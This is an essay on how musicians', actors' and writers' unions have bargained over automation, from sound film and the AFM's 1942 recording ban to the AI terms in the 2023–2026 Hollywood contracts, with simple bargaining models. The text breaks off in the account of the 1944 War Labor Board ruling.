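# What Creative Unions' Fights over Automation Predict for Bargaining over AI

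## The unions, the employers and the terms of their contracts

Unions of musicians, actors and screenwriters have bargained over machines for more than a century. Player pianos came first, then sound film, records on the radio, television reruns, synthesizers and streaming, and in the past few years software that can write a script or produce a convincing face and voice. The unions have faced much the same question each time, which is what they can get from employers when a machine can do or copy their members' work, and for how long. The answers range from almost nothing, for the theater orchestras that sound film put out of work, to payments that performers still receive decades after the job. Much depends on an unusual kind of contract that covers a whole industry and still applies when a worker changes jobs.

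### The parties

The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) represents instrumentalists in the United States and Canada, from symphony players to the people who record film scores. It dates from 1896 and has 70,000 members, according to its *About AFM*. *Timeline of Labor Issues in the U.S. Music Industry*, by the music historian Elijah Wald, puts its membership at 232,000 in 1948. The British Musicians' Union dates from 1893. It had 36,901 members at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Return for a Trade Union*, a form that British unions file with a public regulator.

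SAG-AFTRA represents actors, stunt performers, dancers, singers and broadcasters. The Screen Actors Guild and the American Federation of Television and Radio Artists merged to form it in 2012. SAG-AFTRA (2023) put its membership at 160,000, and the union still gave about that figure in 2025. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) consists of two unions, East and West, which bargain together over film, television and streaming. WGA East reports more than 7,500 members, some of whom work in news and podcasts. WGA West had 11,799 full members in 2025 and 5,664 in other categories, according to the encyclopedia entry *Writers Guild of America West*.

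The unions do most of their film and television bargaining with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), the trade association that represents the major US studios and streaming services. The AMPTP says it negotiates 58 industry-wide agreements on behalf of hundreds of producers, with actors, writers, musicians, directors, stagehands, electricians and drivers. The number of large employers it represents is shrinking. The Writers Guild of America West (2026) and the Writers Guild of America East sued in July 2026 to stop Paramount Skydance from merging with Warner Bros. Discovery, arguing that the merger would harm writers, and settled in September.

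Some employers bargain separately. Netflix has had its own contract with SAG-AFTRA since 2019, and *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Tentative Deal With Netflix on Stand-Alone Contract* (Fuster, 2026) reported a tentative new one in November 2026. Advertisers deal with the actors through the Joint Policy Committee, and the big record labels deal directly with the AFM. A union's relations with these groups can differ widely. The AFM's 2024 film and television agreement took 12 days of talks, according to the AMPTP's *The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) Ratifies Contract*, and brought musicians some terms on AI and their first streaming residual (a residual is a payment to a performer or writer when finished work is shown or sold again), but the union is now in court with two of the record labels.

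### How the bargaining works

Most members of these unions work by the job. A television writer may spend twenty weeks on one series and then have to find the next. Members can't build up health insurance or a pension with a single employer, so their contracts tie benefits to work across the industry. Under the writers' 2026 contract, each company pays 16.25% of a writer's earnings, up to a cap, into a common health fund. According to the Writers Guild of America's summary, a writer who earns $46,759 in a year, the threshold set in July 2025, gets coverage and can bank points that extend it through the gaps between jobs.

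Workers with steady jobs are easier to organize. VAN Magazine reported that more than 80% of players in Britain's salaried orchestras belong to the Musicians' Union, compared with around 60% in the freelance ones. Both figures are far above the 22.4% of all British employees who belonged to a union in 2023. Hollywood's unions are strong even though nearly everyone there is a freelancer, probably in large part because of the industry-wide agreement.

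A signatory, meaning a company that has signed such an agreement, must pay at least the agreed rates and follow the agreed rules on the work the contract covers, whoever it hires. Workers get the same basic terms when they move from one signatory studio to another. Each studio knows that its competitors pay the same minimums and that one negotiation has settled the terms for years. These benefits are limited by coverage, the share of an industry's work done under the union's agreement. Unions have to bring in new kinds of producer one at a time. In November 2026, the Writers Guild of America West announced that it had organized the writers at DramaWave, which makes "microdramas", serials with very short episodes.

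The AMPTP bargains with the unions one at a time. In 2026 it started talks with SAG-AFTRA in February, paused them after five weeks to bargain with the writers, resumed them in late April and started talks with the directors on May 11, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The first settlement in a round tends to set a pattern, especially on annual raises, that later unions find hard to beat. SAG-AFTRA advertised its 2023 raises, 7% immediately and another 4% the following July, as a break with the pattern. It also told members that other unions could model their contracts on its AI language. A good clause on technology can spread through the industry this way, and a weak one presumably can too.

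Scale is the minimum pay that an agreement sets for a kind of work. A film star or an established screenwriter has an agent who negotiates higher pay. In the writers' 2026 contract, scale for a "page-one rewrite", in which the writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing screenplay, is $57,500 on a high-budget film and $31,500 on a low-budget one. Some protections apply only up to a certain level of pay. A company that hires a writer for a first draft must also guarantee a second step of paid work, but only if the fee is no more than 225% of the minimum. Writers paid more than that are in effect expected to look after themselves. A star's personal contract can likewise rule out the use of machines, while a background actor with one day's work has only the protections the union negotiated.

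An American union normally promises not to strike over the matters a contract covers while that contract is in force, so strikes come when it expires, which is also when the union has the most leverage. SAG-AFTRA's 2020 film and television contracts expired in the summer of 2023. The actors struck on July 14, returned to work on November 9, and got a new agreement that lasted until June 30, 2026.

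These contracts usually last three years. In 2026 the studios asked for four, for the sake of stability, and the actors agreed only after the employers offered them enough in return, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The writers also accepted four years, and their contract runs to May 1, 2030. AI can change a lot in that time, and if a new kind of software arrives in 2028, both unions will ordinarily have to rely on whatever relevant terms their contracts already contain.

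Members vote on each deal, and a simple majority of those voting decides. Actors approved their 2023 contract by 78% on a turnout of 38%, and their 2026 contract by 91% on a turnout of 19%. Writers approved their 2026 contract by 90%, with 4,738 votes cast, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). The actors' low turnout in 2026 may reflect a calm year more than a lack of enthusiasm. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) described the talks as free of drama and a walkout as never likely.

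Most of a contract's terms still apply after it expires, and the employers still have a legal duty to bargain, though they do not have to concede anything or keep to a timetable. Arbitration, however, lapses. In 2023 SAG-AFTRA warned its members that if they voted the deal down, the old pay and conditions would still bind the studios, but the union would need a separate agreement to arbitrate claims that arose after the contract expired.

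The union also let some members work during the strike by signing interim agreements that allowed individual producers to go on filming if they accepted its terms. The drawback was that the struck companies could eventually buy the finished films and series.

Arbitration is a binding decision on a contract dispute by a private judge whom both sides accept. Most enforcement between strikes happens this way, and the unions care who the judges are. The writers' 2026 contract added five arbitrators to the Los Angeles panel, to replace four the parties had removed, and five for New York. An arbitrator applies the words of the contract, so loose wording leaves the arbitrator a great deal to decide. The 2026 actors' contract allows AI-generated performers where they bring "significant additional value" to a production, but the two sides did not define the phrase, as TheWrap noted.

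British unions have less of this machinery. British law presumes that a collective agreement is not an enforceable contract unless the parties state in writing that it is. Its terms become binding mainly when individual contracts incorporate them.

### Replacing, storing and imitating

A machine can do at least three different things to a performer or writer, and the unions' means of resisting differ with each.

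A machine can replace a live performer at the place where the performer worked. Theaters were using player pianos in this way before the First World War. Wald records that between 1912 and 1916 the AFM authorized its local branches to demand that theaters hire members to operate any instrument that replaced all or part of an orchestra. It backed the demand with a boycott of the Wurlitzer company and with help from the stagehands' union, whose members included the projectionists. In 1916 it added a rule that a music machine must not interfere with a local's minimum number of players. Disputes of this kind are about jobs in a particular building, where other workers can put pressure on the same manager.

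A machine can also store a performance and repeat it, so the employer still needs the musician, but only once. The standard example is radio stations that played records. The AFM's president, Joseph Weber, complained in 1937 that barely a tenth of the country's 600 commercial stations employed musicians. By 1942 programs with music filled 76% of broadcast time on standard stations, and more than 55% of those programs used recordings. A lawsuit by the bandleader Fred Waring, also in Wald, gives a sense of how much a station could save by using records. Waring's orchestra charged $13,500 a week to perform, while a station could buy one of its records for 75 cents. In 1935 the union's Chicago branch got local broadcasters to agree to destroy each record after playing it once.

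Recording at least leaves a union something to bargain with. Its members can refuse to make new records, and they can ask for a share of the money that existing records continue to earn. But the musicians who play on the records are paid for a product that puts other members out of work.

Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video after training on existing works, is a newer form of automation that can imitate performers without replaying anything a particular person performed. The AFM is suing the record companies Universal and Warner, alleging that they broke the union agreement by licensing recordings to Suno and Udio, two services that generate songs, without paying the musicians who played on those recordings, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*. The union is also renegotiating its main recording contract. On its campaign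 site, *Human Made Human Paid*, it demands consent, credit and compensation when AI developers use members' work. The site gave November 3, 2026, as the date for talks with the labels to resume.

Refusing to work is a weaker threat against AI than it was against records, because the recordings that the software learns from already exist. The unions can still claim a share of the licensing money, which depends on the wording of contracts that mostly predate the technology, or make claims under copyrights, which the musicians and writers often do not own. In September 2026, SAG-AFTRA, the AFM and both writers' guilds filed a joint brief in the copyright litigation against OpenAI on behalf of more than 250,000 workers, by their own count.

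One invention can do more than one of these things. Sound film stored one studio orchestra's playing and replaced the pit orchestras in theaters. A digital replica, a computer-made copy of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness, is made from stored material but used to create performances the person never gave, so a contract clause suited to recordings may work poorly for replicas.

### Disputes from 1927 to 2026

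The dates for the radio and recording disputes up to 1948 follow Wald.

| Years | Union and employers | At issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 to early 1930s | AFM and Musicians' Union; cinema owners | Sound film | Most theater orchestras disappear |
| 1937–39 | AFM; radio networks and stations | Records and network programs in place of local musicians | Stations hire more players under a two-year plan, which lapses after an antitrust warning |
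| 1942–44 | AFM; record companies | Records | A refusal to record ends with royalties into a union fund |
| 1948 | AFM; record companies | New legal limits on the fund | A second refusal; the royalties continue through an independent trust |
| 1960 | Screen Actors Guild and WGA; film studios | Cinema films on television | Strikes win residuals on newer films |
| 1980 | Screen actors' unions; studios and networks | Home video and pay television | A strike wins a share of the revenue |
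| 2003 | AFM's New York local; Broadway producers | Virtual orchestras and smaller pits | Minimum orchestra sizes fall but survive |
| 2007–08 | WGA; AMPTP | Distribution over the internet | A 100-day strike wins residuals for online use |
| 2023 | WGA and SAG-AFTRA; AMPTP | Streaming pay and generative AI | Two long strikes; contract terms on AI |
| 2024–25 | SAG-AFTRA; video game companies | Digital replicas | A strike of about eleven months wins consent and disclosure terms |
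| 2026 | WGA and SAG-AFTRA; AMPTP | AI-generated performers; scripts as training data | Four-year contracts without a strike |

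## Bargaining leverage, and why theater musicians lost to sound film

*The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953), a history of the AFM, reports that about 22,000 musicians played in the pits of American theaters in 1926, most of them accompanying silent films. They made up nearly a fifth of the union's members. Ten years later most of those jobs were gone, and neither strikes nor an expensive advertising campaign had brought them back. The union was as well organized in 1928 as in 1926, but theaters with sound film no longer needed its members.

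### Outside options

Economists who study bargaining usually start with what each side would get if the talks failed, which they call its outside option. For a theater, this is what it can earn without an orchestra, and for the musicians, it is what they can earn from dances, teaching or another trade. An agreement makes sense only if the two sides can earn more together than apart. The extra is called the surplus, and each side ends up with its outside option plus some part of it.

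In symbols, the union's members get

d_U + b(V − d_U − d_E)

where V is everything the two sides earn together, d_U is the union's outside option, d_E is the employer's, and b is the union's share of the surplus, somewhere between 0 and 1. The employer gets d_E plus the rest of the surplus. The mathematician John Nash derived the even split, with b at one half, in 1950, from a few conditions that a reasonable settlement between two equally placed bargainers should meet. Later economists let b vary to allow for differences in patience, strike funds and unity.

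Suppose a theater with a 15-piece orchestra takes in $2,000 a week after paying for everything except the musicians. Without music, few people come and the theater clears $300. The musicians could earn a total of $500 elsewhere. The surplus from working together is $1,200, and if they split it evenly, the musicians get $1,100 and the theater gets $900. Then the owner installs a machine that plays music well enough for the theater to clear $1,300 with no orchestra. These numbers are invented. The last column adds a slump in the musicians' other work.

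| Dollars a week | No machine | Machine | Machine, and little other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint earnings, V | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Theater's outside option, d_E | 300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Musicians' outside option, d_U | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| Surplus | 1,200 | 200 | 500 |
| Musicians get | 1,100 | 600 | 450 |
| Theater gets | 900 | 1,400 | 1,550 |

In the second column, the musicians play as well as in the first and audiences still prefer them to the machine, but their pay drops by almost half. With an even split, every dollar that the machine adds to the theater's outside option lowers the orchestra's pay by 50 cents. If the theater could clear more than $1,500 without musicians, there would be no surplus to split and no wage that both sides would accept, so the theater would drop the orchestra, however skilled its negotiators were. In the last column, the surplus is larger than in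 the second because hungry musicians will work for less, but the musicians are worse off than in the second.

The model treats the union as one person, though in practice some members keep their jobs and others lose them. It also has no strikes, because both sides know all the numbers and settle at once. Real strikes often happen because the two sides disagree about how long the employer can hold out.

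### When higher pay costs jobs

A union also has to worry about how many jobs it will lose if it wins higher pay. Alfred Marshall set out the main conditions in the 1890s and John Hicks refined them in 1932, so economists call them the Hicks-Marshall conditions. Employers cut few jobs in response to a raise when

- they can't easily use machines or other workers instead;
- customers will keep buying even if the price goes up;
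- the substitutes are scarce, so that their price climbs as employers turn to them;
- the workers' pay is a small part of total costs.

Hicks showed that the last condition can fail. If employers can buy as much of everything else as they like at a fixed price, the percentage of jobs lost for each 1% rise in pay is roughly

sη + (1 − s)σ

where s is labor's share of costs, η (eta) measures how readily customers stop buying when the price rises, and σ (sigma) measures how readily the employer can replace labor with something else. Take a group of workers who account for a tenth of costs, with η at 1. If nothing can replace them, σ is zero and a 10% raise costs about 1% of the jobs. If σ is 3, the same raise costs about 28%. Being a small item in the budget protects workers who are hard to replace and does nothing for the others.

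Theater musicians in the mid-1920s were about as hard to replace as any workers in the country. In *President Weber's Annual Report* to the union's 1931 convention, Joseph Weber recalled that exhibitors had tried showing films without music in the early days and audiences had stayed away. Local branches also fixed the number of players for each theater, so a manager could not save money by hiring fewer. Strikes were unusually costly to the employer because, as Weber (1931) pointed out, a factory can make up lost production afterwards, but a theater that closes for a night loses that night's ticket sales for good. In the model's terms, d_E was close to zero, or negative once rent was due.

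### The price of an orchestra

Warner Brothers showed its first film with synchronized sound in August 1926. Its Vitaphone system played a phonograph disc in time with the picture. Fox followed in 1927 with Movietone, which put the sound on the film itself.

According to Leiter, fifteen players at an average of $60 a week cost a theater $46,800 a year, not counting the conductor's pay. Sound equipment cost $13,500 to $15,000 for a house with 2,500 to 3,500 seats and $9,000 for one with 750 to 1,250. TIME's *Musicians' Plight* (1929) printed nearly identical figures, though it put the top equipment price at $15,500. It credited the equipment prices to the Radio Corporation of America, which sold such equipment.

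The orchestra's pay came to $900 a week, so a $15,000 installation paid for itself in about 17 weeks, before running costs. Small theaters had less to save. At the same wage per player, a theater with seven players would have needed about 21 weeks to recover the price of a $9,000 installation, and one with two players would have needed about 75 weeks.

Weber reported that sound films were more expensive to show than silent ones, and that owners mostly did not get all of the immense savings they had hoped for. Theaters under union agreements also needed two licensed projectionists instead of one and a boy. But owners generally paid for the equipment in instalments, so they could start saving on wages before they had paid it off.

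A payback of 17 weeks probably understates the musicians' problem. Theaters also bought sound equipment because the public wanted to hear actors talk and nearby competitors had it. Once a theater had the equipment, the recorded score came with the film, so live music cost $900 a week and recorded music cost almost nothing. A pay cut would not have changed the decision, because even at half pay the orchestra would have cost as much as the largest installation in about 33 weeks.

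### Ten years of resistance

The union's leaders hoped at first that sound was a fad. Leiter writes that Weber did not know what to do and so did nothing. For a while, existing contracts protected the musicians' pay. Many ran for a full season or several years, and a theater that installed sound partway through a contract still owed the musicians their wages.

Musicians in St. Louis got the best early result. *Musicians vs. the Talkies* (2010) reports that they held two successful strikes in 1927 and won seven weeks at full pay for orchestras that did not play, since the films already had sound. The article, which condenses a chapter by the historian Robin D. G. Kelley, appeared in Allegro, the magazine of the AFM's New York branch, Local 802. Some theaters elsewhere paid orchestras to play for 90 seconds between shows. TIME reported in May 1929 that musicians at the Strand in Akron, Ohio,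 played for 15 minutes a day but would break their contract if they did not sit in the pit for three hours on weekdays and six on Sundays. Other owners paid to get out of their contracts, for sums that Weber put at between $200 and $46,000.

Theaters paid to end these jobs because they had signed contracts before the sound equipment arrived. In 1928 locals in Des Moines, Omaha, Seattle, Chicago and other cities tried to repeat what the St. Louis local had done, but their strikes did not stop the layoffs.

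The union charged theater players 2% of their pay to fund its campaign against sound, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) used the payments to estimate employment. The number of theater musicians who paid fell from 19,780 in the year to mid-1929 to 13,860 the next year and 9,795 the year after that. Over roughly the same time, the number of theaters with sound rose from 1,300 in January 1929 to 13,128, out of about 22,000, in January 1931. Other figures from the period are much less reliable. TIME reported in 1929 that sound films had thrown 35,000 musicians out of work, which is more than theaters had employed in 1926. Leiter puts theater employment at around 5,000 from 1930 onward, but the union's count was still almost twice that in 1930–31, so the fall to 5,000 must have come somewhat later.

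Weber responded by appealing to the public. Late in 1929 the union began buying newspaper advertisements in which a robot plucked brutally at a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. TIME reported some 600 papers in the first round and a budget of up to $500,000. Weber told the magazine that the union was not trying to hinder any industry. In the advertisements, the union wrote much more about culture than about jobs, and argued that "canned music" debased the art.

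In early 1930 the union invited readers to join a Music Defense League by clipping and mailing a coupon, and more than three million people did. Over two years the campaign cost nearly $1 million and ran advertisements in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines. Many papers published sympathetic editorials, and Leiter suspects that the advertising money was part of the reason. The union also organized a "Living Music Day" in more than 120 cities. Local bands played free in shops that had bought advertisements in a newspaper supplement, but very few union locals wanted to repeat the event.

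Leiter thinks the League slowed the loss of theater jobs, though he calls its success quite limited. Weber claimed more, telling the 1931 convention that the public had turned against filmed musical shows and that theaters would soon be hiring again. But he was defending his own policy to delegates who were about to decide whether to keep paying for it, and the number of theater players had dropped by another 4,000 in the year he was describing. Signing a coupon cost nothing and didn't commit the signer to anything, not even to avoiding theaters that had dismissed their orchestras.

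Before the 1930–31 season, the five biggest theater companies agreed among themselves to hire only as many musicians as they thought they needed and to stop guaranteeing a season's work. If a local could not settle with one of them, the others would not settle with it either. They were prepared to close theaters in a city for a considerable time. They also wanted lower wages, longer hours and free rehearsals. Weber threatened trouble in every theater and film studio in the country, and planned a general strike of the musicians who still had theater jobs. Within about a week the companies dropped their demands on pay and hours. They remained free to decide how many musicians to hire and how long the season would last, and left each local to negotiate what it could on both.

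So the union protected the wage, but most of the jobs it covered were lost. Average pay had also held up in the first wave of layoffs. Leiter's payroll totals work out to about $50 a week per player in both 1929 and 1930, while the number of players fell by more than a quarter. The companies could afford this compromise because the musicians they still wanted mostly played for live acts, which no soundtrack could accompany, so employing them still produced a surplus for the two sides to divide.

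Several locals kept striking over the number of musicians theaters would employ. Weber thought the long strikes had mostly won better terms than the locals would otherwise have got, but he acknowledged that no theater had closed because musicians refused to play in it. Some struck theaters had lost money, and he believed that many independent owners would have given in, but the big companies could absorb the losses. He had once welcomed the growth of the chains because one corporation was easier to deal with than hundreds of small owners.

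The last campaign was in New York. In the summer of 1936 Local 802 gave up on persuasion and called a mass meeting at the Manhattan Opera House, where close to 5,000 people demanded the return of "flesh", meaning live performers, to movie theaters. Members picketed across the city, handed out 50,000 buttons and sent committees to theater managers, who promised nothing. In 1937 the local concentrated on a single chain, RKO, which had 28 theaters in the city and had converted old vaudeville houses to film. Two hundred musicians staged a sit-in at the RKO Palace. That June the national convention refused to back the campaign, and on July 8 the local's board called off the strike because money was running out.

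The jobs never came back. By Leiter's count, 458 of the country's 9,635 theaters with 500 seats or more employed musicians in 1950, and only 57 employed them all year.

### Cost, taste and the Depression

How easily sound film could do theater musicians' work mattered more than how much the musicians cost. Dismissing the biggest orchestras would have saved owners the most, but those orchestras, in the movie palaces, fared best. The Roxy and the Capitol in New York still had orchestras of 50 to 75 in 1931, while thousands of ordinary picture houses had dismissed a pianist or a handful of players. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explained the difference by what the musicians did. A soundtrack replaced the whole job of musicians in ordinary houses, who only accompanied the film, but palace orchestras also gave concerts and accompanied the stage acts.

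A second study by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931), of movie theaters in Washington, D.C., shows the same pattern in more detail. The three big presentation houses cut their musicians from 78 to 61. The five first-class downtown theaters that showed only films went from 58 to 8. The smaller neighborhood houses for white audiences had employed 14 and kept none, and the theaters for Black audiences went from 23 to 2. These figures suggest that the bureau's claim a few months earlier, that sound made no difference to employment in the palaces, was too strong.

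Washington also offers the best evidence on whether the Depression, rather than sound, explains the job losses. The bureau chose the city because it seemed to have suffered less than any other of its size, and because all its movie theaters had sound. White theaters still lost about 60% of their musicians, a little more than the national loss over two years. The first Washington theater installed sound in December 1927 and the last by the middle of 1930, but the layoffs came all at once in October 1930, when the musicians' local signed a new agreement with the owners. The old agreement had apparently protected some players for almost three years after sound arrived.

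The Depression made things worse. Theater managers with falling receipts cut the vaudeville acts and the musicians who accompanied them. The slump also left musicians with few other jobs to turn to. Of 101 displaced players whom the bureau tried to trace in Washington, only 11 had found full-time musical work in the city. Another 19 had part-time musical work, 21 had changed occupation, 20 had left the city and 22 had no job at all. The bureau could not trace the remaining eight. One organist who had earned $62 a week became chief usher in the same theater at $10, plus $15 for doing its advertising. But if the slump had been the main cause, some of the jobs should have returned with prosperity, and the 1950 figures suggest that they did not.

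British musicians also lost their cinema work to sound film. Izod's *Screen Tests*, an article based on the Musicians' Union's archive, gives figures for Scotland. In September 1929 the union had 70 unemployed musicians there, and 14 cinemas had sound. A year later between 480 and 500 were out of work, and only 27 cinemas had yet to convert. By January 1931 about two dozen musicians were left, in ten cinemas at most. The British union was in a weaker position than the AFM. After the General Strike of 1926, many cinema owners had ignored a legal ruling that entitled musicians to a day off each week, and enough players had gone along with it. The union lost the orchestras much as the AFM did, but it won less severance and delay, at least in Izod's account. It is uncertain how much of the unemployment among British musicians was due to sound. In Hansard (1931), the record of Parliament, the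 Minister of Labour reported that 4,478 musicians were registered as wholly unemployed that June and admitted that no information existed on the cause.

Audience preferences are harder to establish. Allegro reports that weekly attendance at American movies rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, and takes this as a sign that the public did not miss the orchestras. But attendance figures from these years are rough (Weber's for 1931 was 16 million), and many people who bought tickets to films with speech, music and a story may still have preferred a live orchestra. When a New York newspaper asked six passersby, five said they would like the orchestras back. This preference would have helped the musicians only if enough people had chosen a theater for its orchestra or paid more to hear one.

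### Whether a different strategy would have worked

The St. Louis local and several others wanted the union to stop sound films by having musicians refuse to record for the studios. They argued that without musicians there would be no soundtracks, and the theaters would have to take their orchestras back. James Petrillo, who ran the Chicago local, said musicians were unlike other workers displaced by machines because they were making the very product that put them out of work. The conventions of 1928 and 1929 sided with Weber and rejected the idea.

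Weber had been tempted by a ban, but later called it an illusion. He did not believe a union could block an invention for good, and he thought a union that stood "against progress" would destroy its own usefulness. He also thought a ban would make the musicians look ridiculous by implying that Americans could hear only what the AFM had approved. His most practical argument was that the studios would offer the best players a guaranteed annual salary to leave the union, and that many would accept.

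The numbers support him on that point. Sound film had created only about 200 studio jobs, at around $500 a week. Recording musicians cost the studios roughly $5 million a year, while theaters were paying their orchestras about $50 million. The film companies owned many of the largest theaters, so they stood to gain as both producers and theater owners. They could have doubled the pay of every studio musician and still come out far ahead. A ban would have meant asking 200 musicians to give up the best-paid orchestral jobs in the country for years, for the sake of 20,000 others.

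His critics could answer that he never tried. Brooks (1997), in a review of *Stage to Studio*, James Kraft's history of musicians and recorded sound, judges that accommodation, together with the Depression, only made matters worse. The union had near-complete control of professional musicians in the 1920s, and a player who left it would have found little work outside the studio. In August 1927 only 140 sound machines were running in the country. A refusal to record at that point might have delayed the studios by a season or two, and delay was valuable to musicians, as it was in St. Louis and Washington. By 1929 it was probably too late. Brooks also thinks that the later attempts to make theaters rehire their orchestras were bound to fail in the long run.

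Help from other unions might have counted for more. The stagehands' union had once backed the musicians against mechanical instruments, but sound film gave its projectionists a reason not to do so again. In Washington, 34 assistants who had earned about $15 a week became licensed operators on $40 to $85, though the number of people working in the white theaters' booths rose only from 103 to 107. That small increase does not support the theater chains' claim that sound had created more jobs in projection booths across the country than it had destroyed in orchestra pits. The two unions had agreed to cooperate in strikes, but the agreement gave displaced musicians no claim on the new work, and projectionists who walked out in sympathy would have been striking against a change that had greatly benefited their trade.

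The union could also have asked for money instead of jobs. The studios still needed musicians to make soundtracks, and sound film was earning enough to pay for some compensation. In the spring of 1929, a committee of Local 802 proposed adding 25% to the price of recorded music and collecting royalties on sound films, with the proceeds going to a relief fund for musicians. The national union instead spent its money on advertisements showing a robot with a harp.

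## The musicians' refusal to record, 1942 to 1948

James Petrillo succeeded Joseph Weber as president of the AFM in June 1940. He imposed the ban on recording that the St. Louis local had urged on Weber, who never tried it. Union members stopped making records on August 1, 1942, and did not record for RCA Victor or Columbia, the two biggest companies, for more than 27 months. They went back only after both companies had agreed to pay the union a fee on every new record.

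Unlike the theater orchestras, Petrillo could withhold something the record companies needed. They could not make dance records without dance bands, and by 1942 nearly every professional musician in the country belonged to the union.

### Petrillo's argument and the Chicago trial

Petrillo still argued, as he had in 1929, that musicians who record are building their own replacements. *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016) quotes a version in which he said that the iceman did not create the refrigerator and the coachman did not build the automobile, but the musician makes the record that puts him out of work at the radio station. This is partly a complaint about fairness, but it also points to a source of leverage, since people who supply a machine with its material can stop supplying it. As in the film studios, though, using that leverage would require well-paid players to give up income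 for the sake of others.

Petrillo tested the idea in Chicago. From February 1, 1937, members of his local needed its board's permission to make records or transcriptions, the discs that companies produced for radio stations. He admitted that the work might move to other cities, and several record companies did leave. Leiter says the ban lasted 18 months and cost members $250,000 in wages, while Wald gives a year and $150,000. Time's *Music*, written in 1937, put the loss at $125,000 and added that the ban had made Petrillo a hero to the labor movement.

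One local could not cut off the country's supply of records. But Petrillo now looked like a rival for Weber's job, so Weber threatened a national recording ban and a strike against the radio networks. The networks and their affiliated stations had been spending $3.5 million a year on musicians. After 14 weeks of talks, they agreed to spend another $2 million, so neither the strike nor the ban took place.

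That agreement lapsed in 1940, after the Justice Department called it illegal. The same year, a federal appeals court ruled that a bandleader's rights in a record ended with its sale, so stations could broadcast records even if the labels said they were for home use only. The Supreme Court let the ruling stand. The union could no longer rely on hiring quotas or property rights, and its remaining leverage was to withhold its members' labor. Since 1938 it had required record companies to take out licenses under which they hired only members, so it could begin a recording ban by letting the licenses run out.

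### August 1942

Petrillo announced the ban at the union's convention in June 1942. He told the delegates that the companies could keep making records if they guaranteed that only households and the armed forces would use them. No company could promise that after the court ruling, and Petrillo named no other terms for months. 99% Invisible's *One Year*, a podcast episode with interviews of several historians, explains his silence as a tactic. Labor leaders had pledged after Pearl Harbor not to strike, and a union without demands could say that its members had merely given up one kind of job.

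The government did not accept the distinction. Elmer Davis, who ran the Office of War Information, wrote to Petrillo on July 28 asking him to keep his pledge of the previous December, according to NAB Reports (1943), a bulletin of the National Association of Broadcasters. Petrillo refused but offered to let musicians record for the armed services.

Most members lost little from the ban, because they went on playing for live radio, concerts, dances and film soundtracks, and few had ever made a living from records. Bandleaders, soloists and the leading symphony orchestras had serious losses, and the orchestras asked the union to lift the ban. The union conceded that symphony records put nobody out of work, but it kept the orchestras out of the studios anyway. In November 1942 the Boston Symphony, the one notable holdout, joined the union after resisting unions for decades. It needed income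 from radio and recordings, and the union was in a position to block both.

### Living without new records

The companies had several weeks' warning and recorded day and night until the end of July. Alden (1942), in a column for radio fans, told record buyers that they would not feel the ban until 1943. DownBeat (2022) estimates that the stockpile was enough for about six months. Harry James recorded "I've Heard That Song Before" on July 31 and had a big hit with it the next spring, but the companies could not stockpile songs that had not been written yet.

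Old records filled some of the gap. In 1939 Columbia issued "All or Nothing at All" by James's band, with an unknown singer named Frank Sinatra, and sold fewer than 8,000 copies. It reissued the recording in 1943 under Sinatra's name and sold a million. When the film *Casablanca* made "As Time Goes By" popular, the companies reissued versions from 1931, since Dooley Wilson, who sang it on screen, could not record it.

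The record companies also tried doing without instruments. Singers did not belong to the AFM, so in 1943 Decca issued records of Dick Haymes with a vocal group in place of a band, and Time reported that Columbia was about to do the same with Sinatra. According to DownBeat, Decca's president had asked Petrillo whether a choir would break the ban, and Petrillo had approved. In June Petrillo changed his mind. He barred the union's arrangers from working on all-vocal records and warned leading singers that the union would eventually take account of what they had done. Bing Crosby still recorded a hit with a choir on July 2. But singers would need union bands again when the dispute was over, and the choral records soon stopped.

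The other substitutes were worse. Leiter mentions harmonicas, ocarinas and one-man bands, which the union did not cover but the public did not much want. Leiter also mentions a few bootleg records under names such as Hal Goodman and Peter Piper. Some records came in from Mexico and Cuba.

Imports from Britain could have undone the ban. The British Musicians' Union promised to keep its members' records out of the United States and Canada, and its members did not resume recording for those markets until the Americans had settled. Martin Block, a disc jockey at WNEW in New York, got British recordings of American tunes through a friend in England. He agreed to stop playing the recordings after the station's musicians struck briefly.

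The war helped the companies at first. Shellac, which came from India, made up about a fifth of the material in a record, and in April 1942 the government cut the industry's supply by 70%. The companies could press far fewer records, so they needed fewer new recordings and the ban hurt them less. But the war also prevented them from moving their sessions to Europe. By the spring of 1943 the stockpiles were running low, and Billboard listed no new records in the week of April 21.

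### Public opinion, the courts and the president

In a Gallup poll at the end of summer 1942, 73% of people wanted the government to take legal action to stop Petrillo, and 12% were opposed. The broadcasters' association attacked him in speeches, pamphlets and cartoons, and he complained that it had spent $1.5 million publicizing his middle name, Caesar. He kept more than 300 hostile drawings on his office walls. The American Federation of Musicians later reprinted many of them in *Eventful Decade*, a booklet for its locals.

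Weber's campaign against sound film won the public's sympathy but saved few jobs. Petrillo managed with very little public sympathy, because the listeners he angered could not make records themselves. Their hostility hurt the union later by helping to bring about the Lea Act of 1946, which restricted the union in radio, and the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted unions in general.

The Justice Department sought an antitrust injunction, but a judge dismissed the suit in October 1942 because federal law barred injunctions in labor disputes. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal the following February. In January 1943 a Senate subcommittee questioned Petrillo, who promised to negotiate. The next month he finally proposed terms, under which the companies would pay a fee on each record into a union fund to hire musicians who were short of work. The companies replied that they owed nothing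 to people they had never employed.

The companies took the case to the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime disputes. The union told the board that there was no labor dispute, although it had just won in court by arguing that there was one. In March 1944 a panel of the board voted two to one against the union. Time reported the panel's finding that there was no important unemployment among musicians, since two in three did not depend on music for a living. In June the full board ordered the musicians back to work, but it conceded the union's main point by telling the companies to negotiate over how much they would pay into a fund. Petrillo still refused, saying that accepting the order would undo the contracts he had by then signed with 86 companies.

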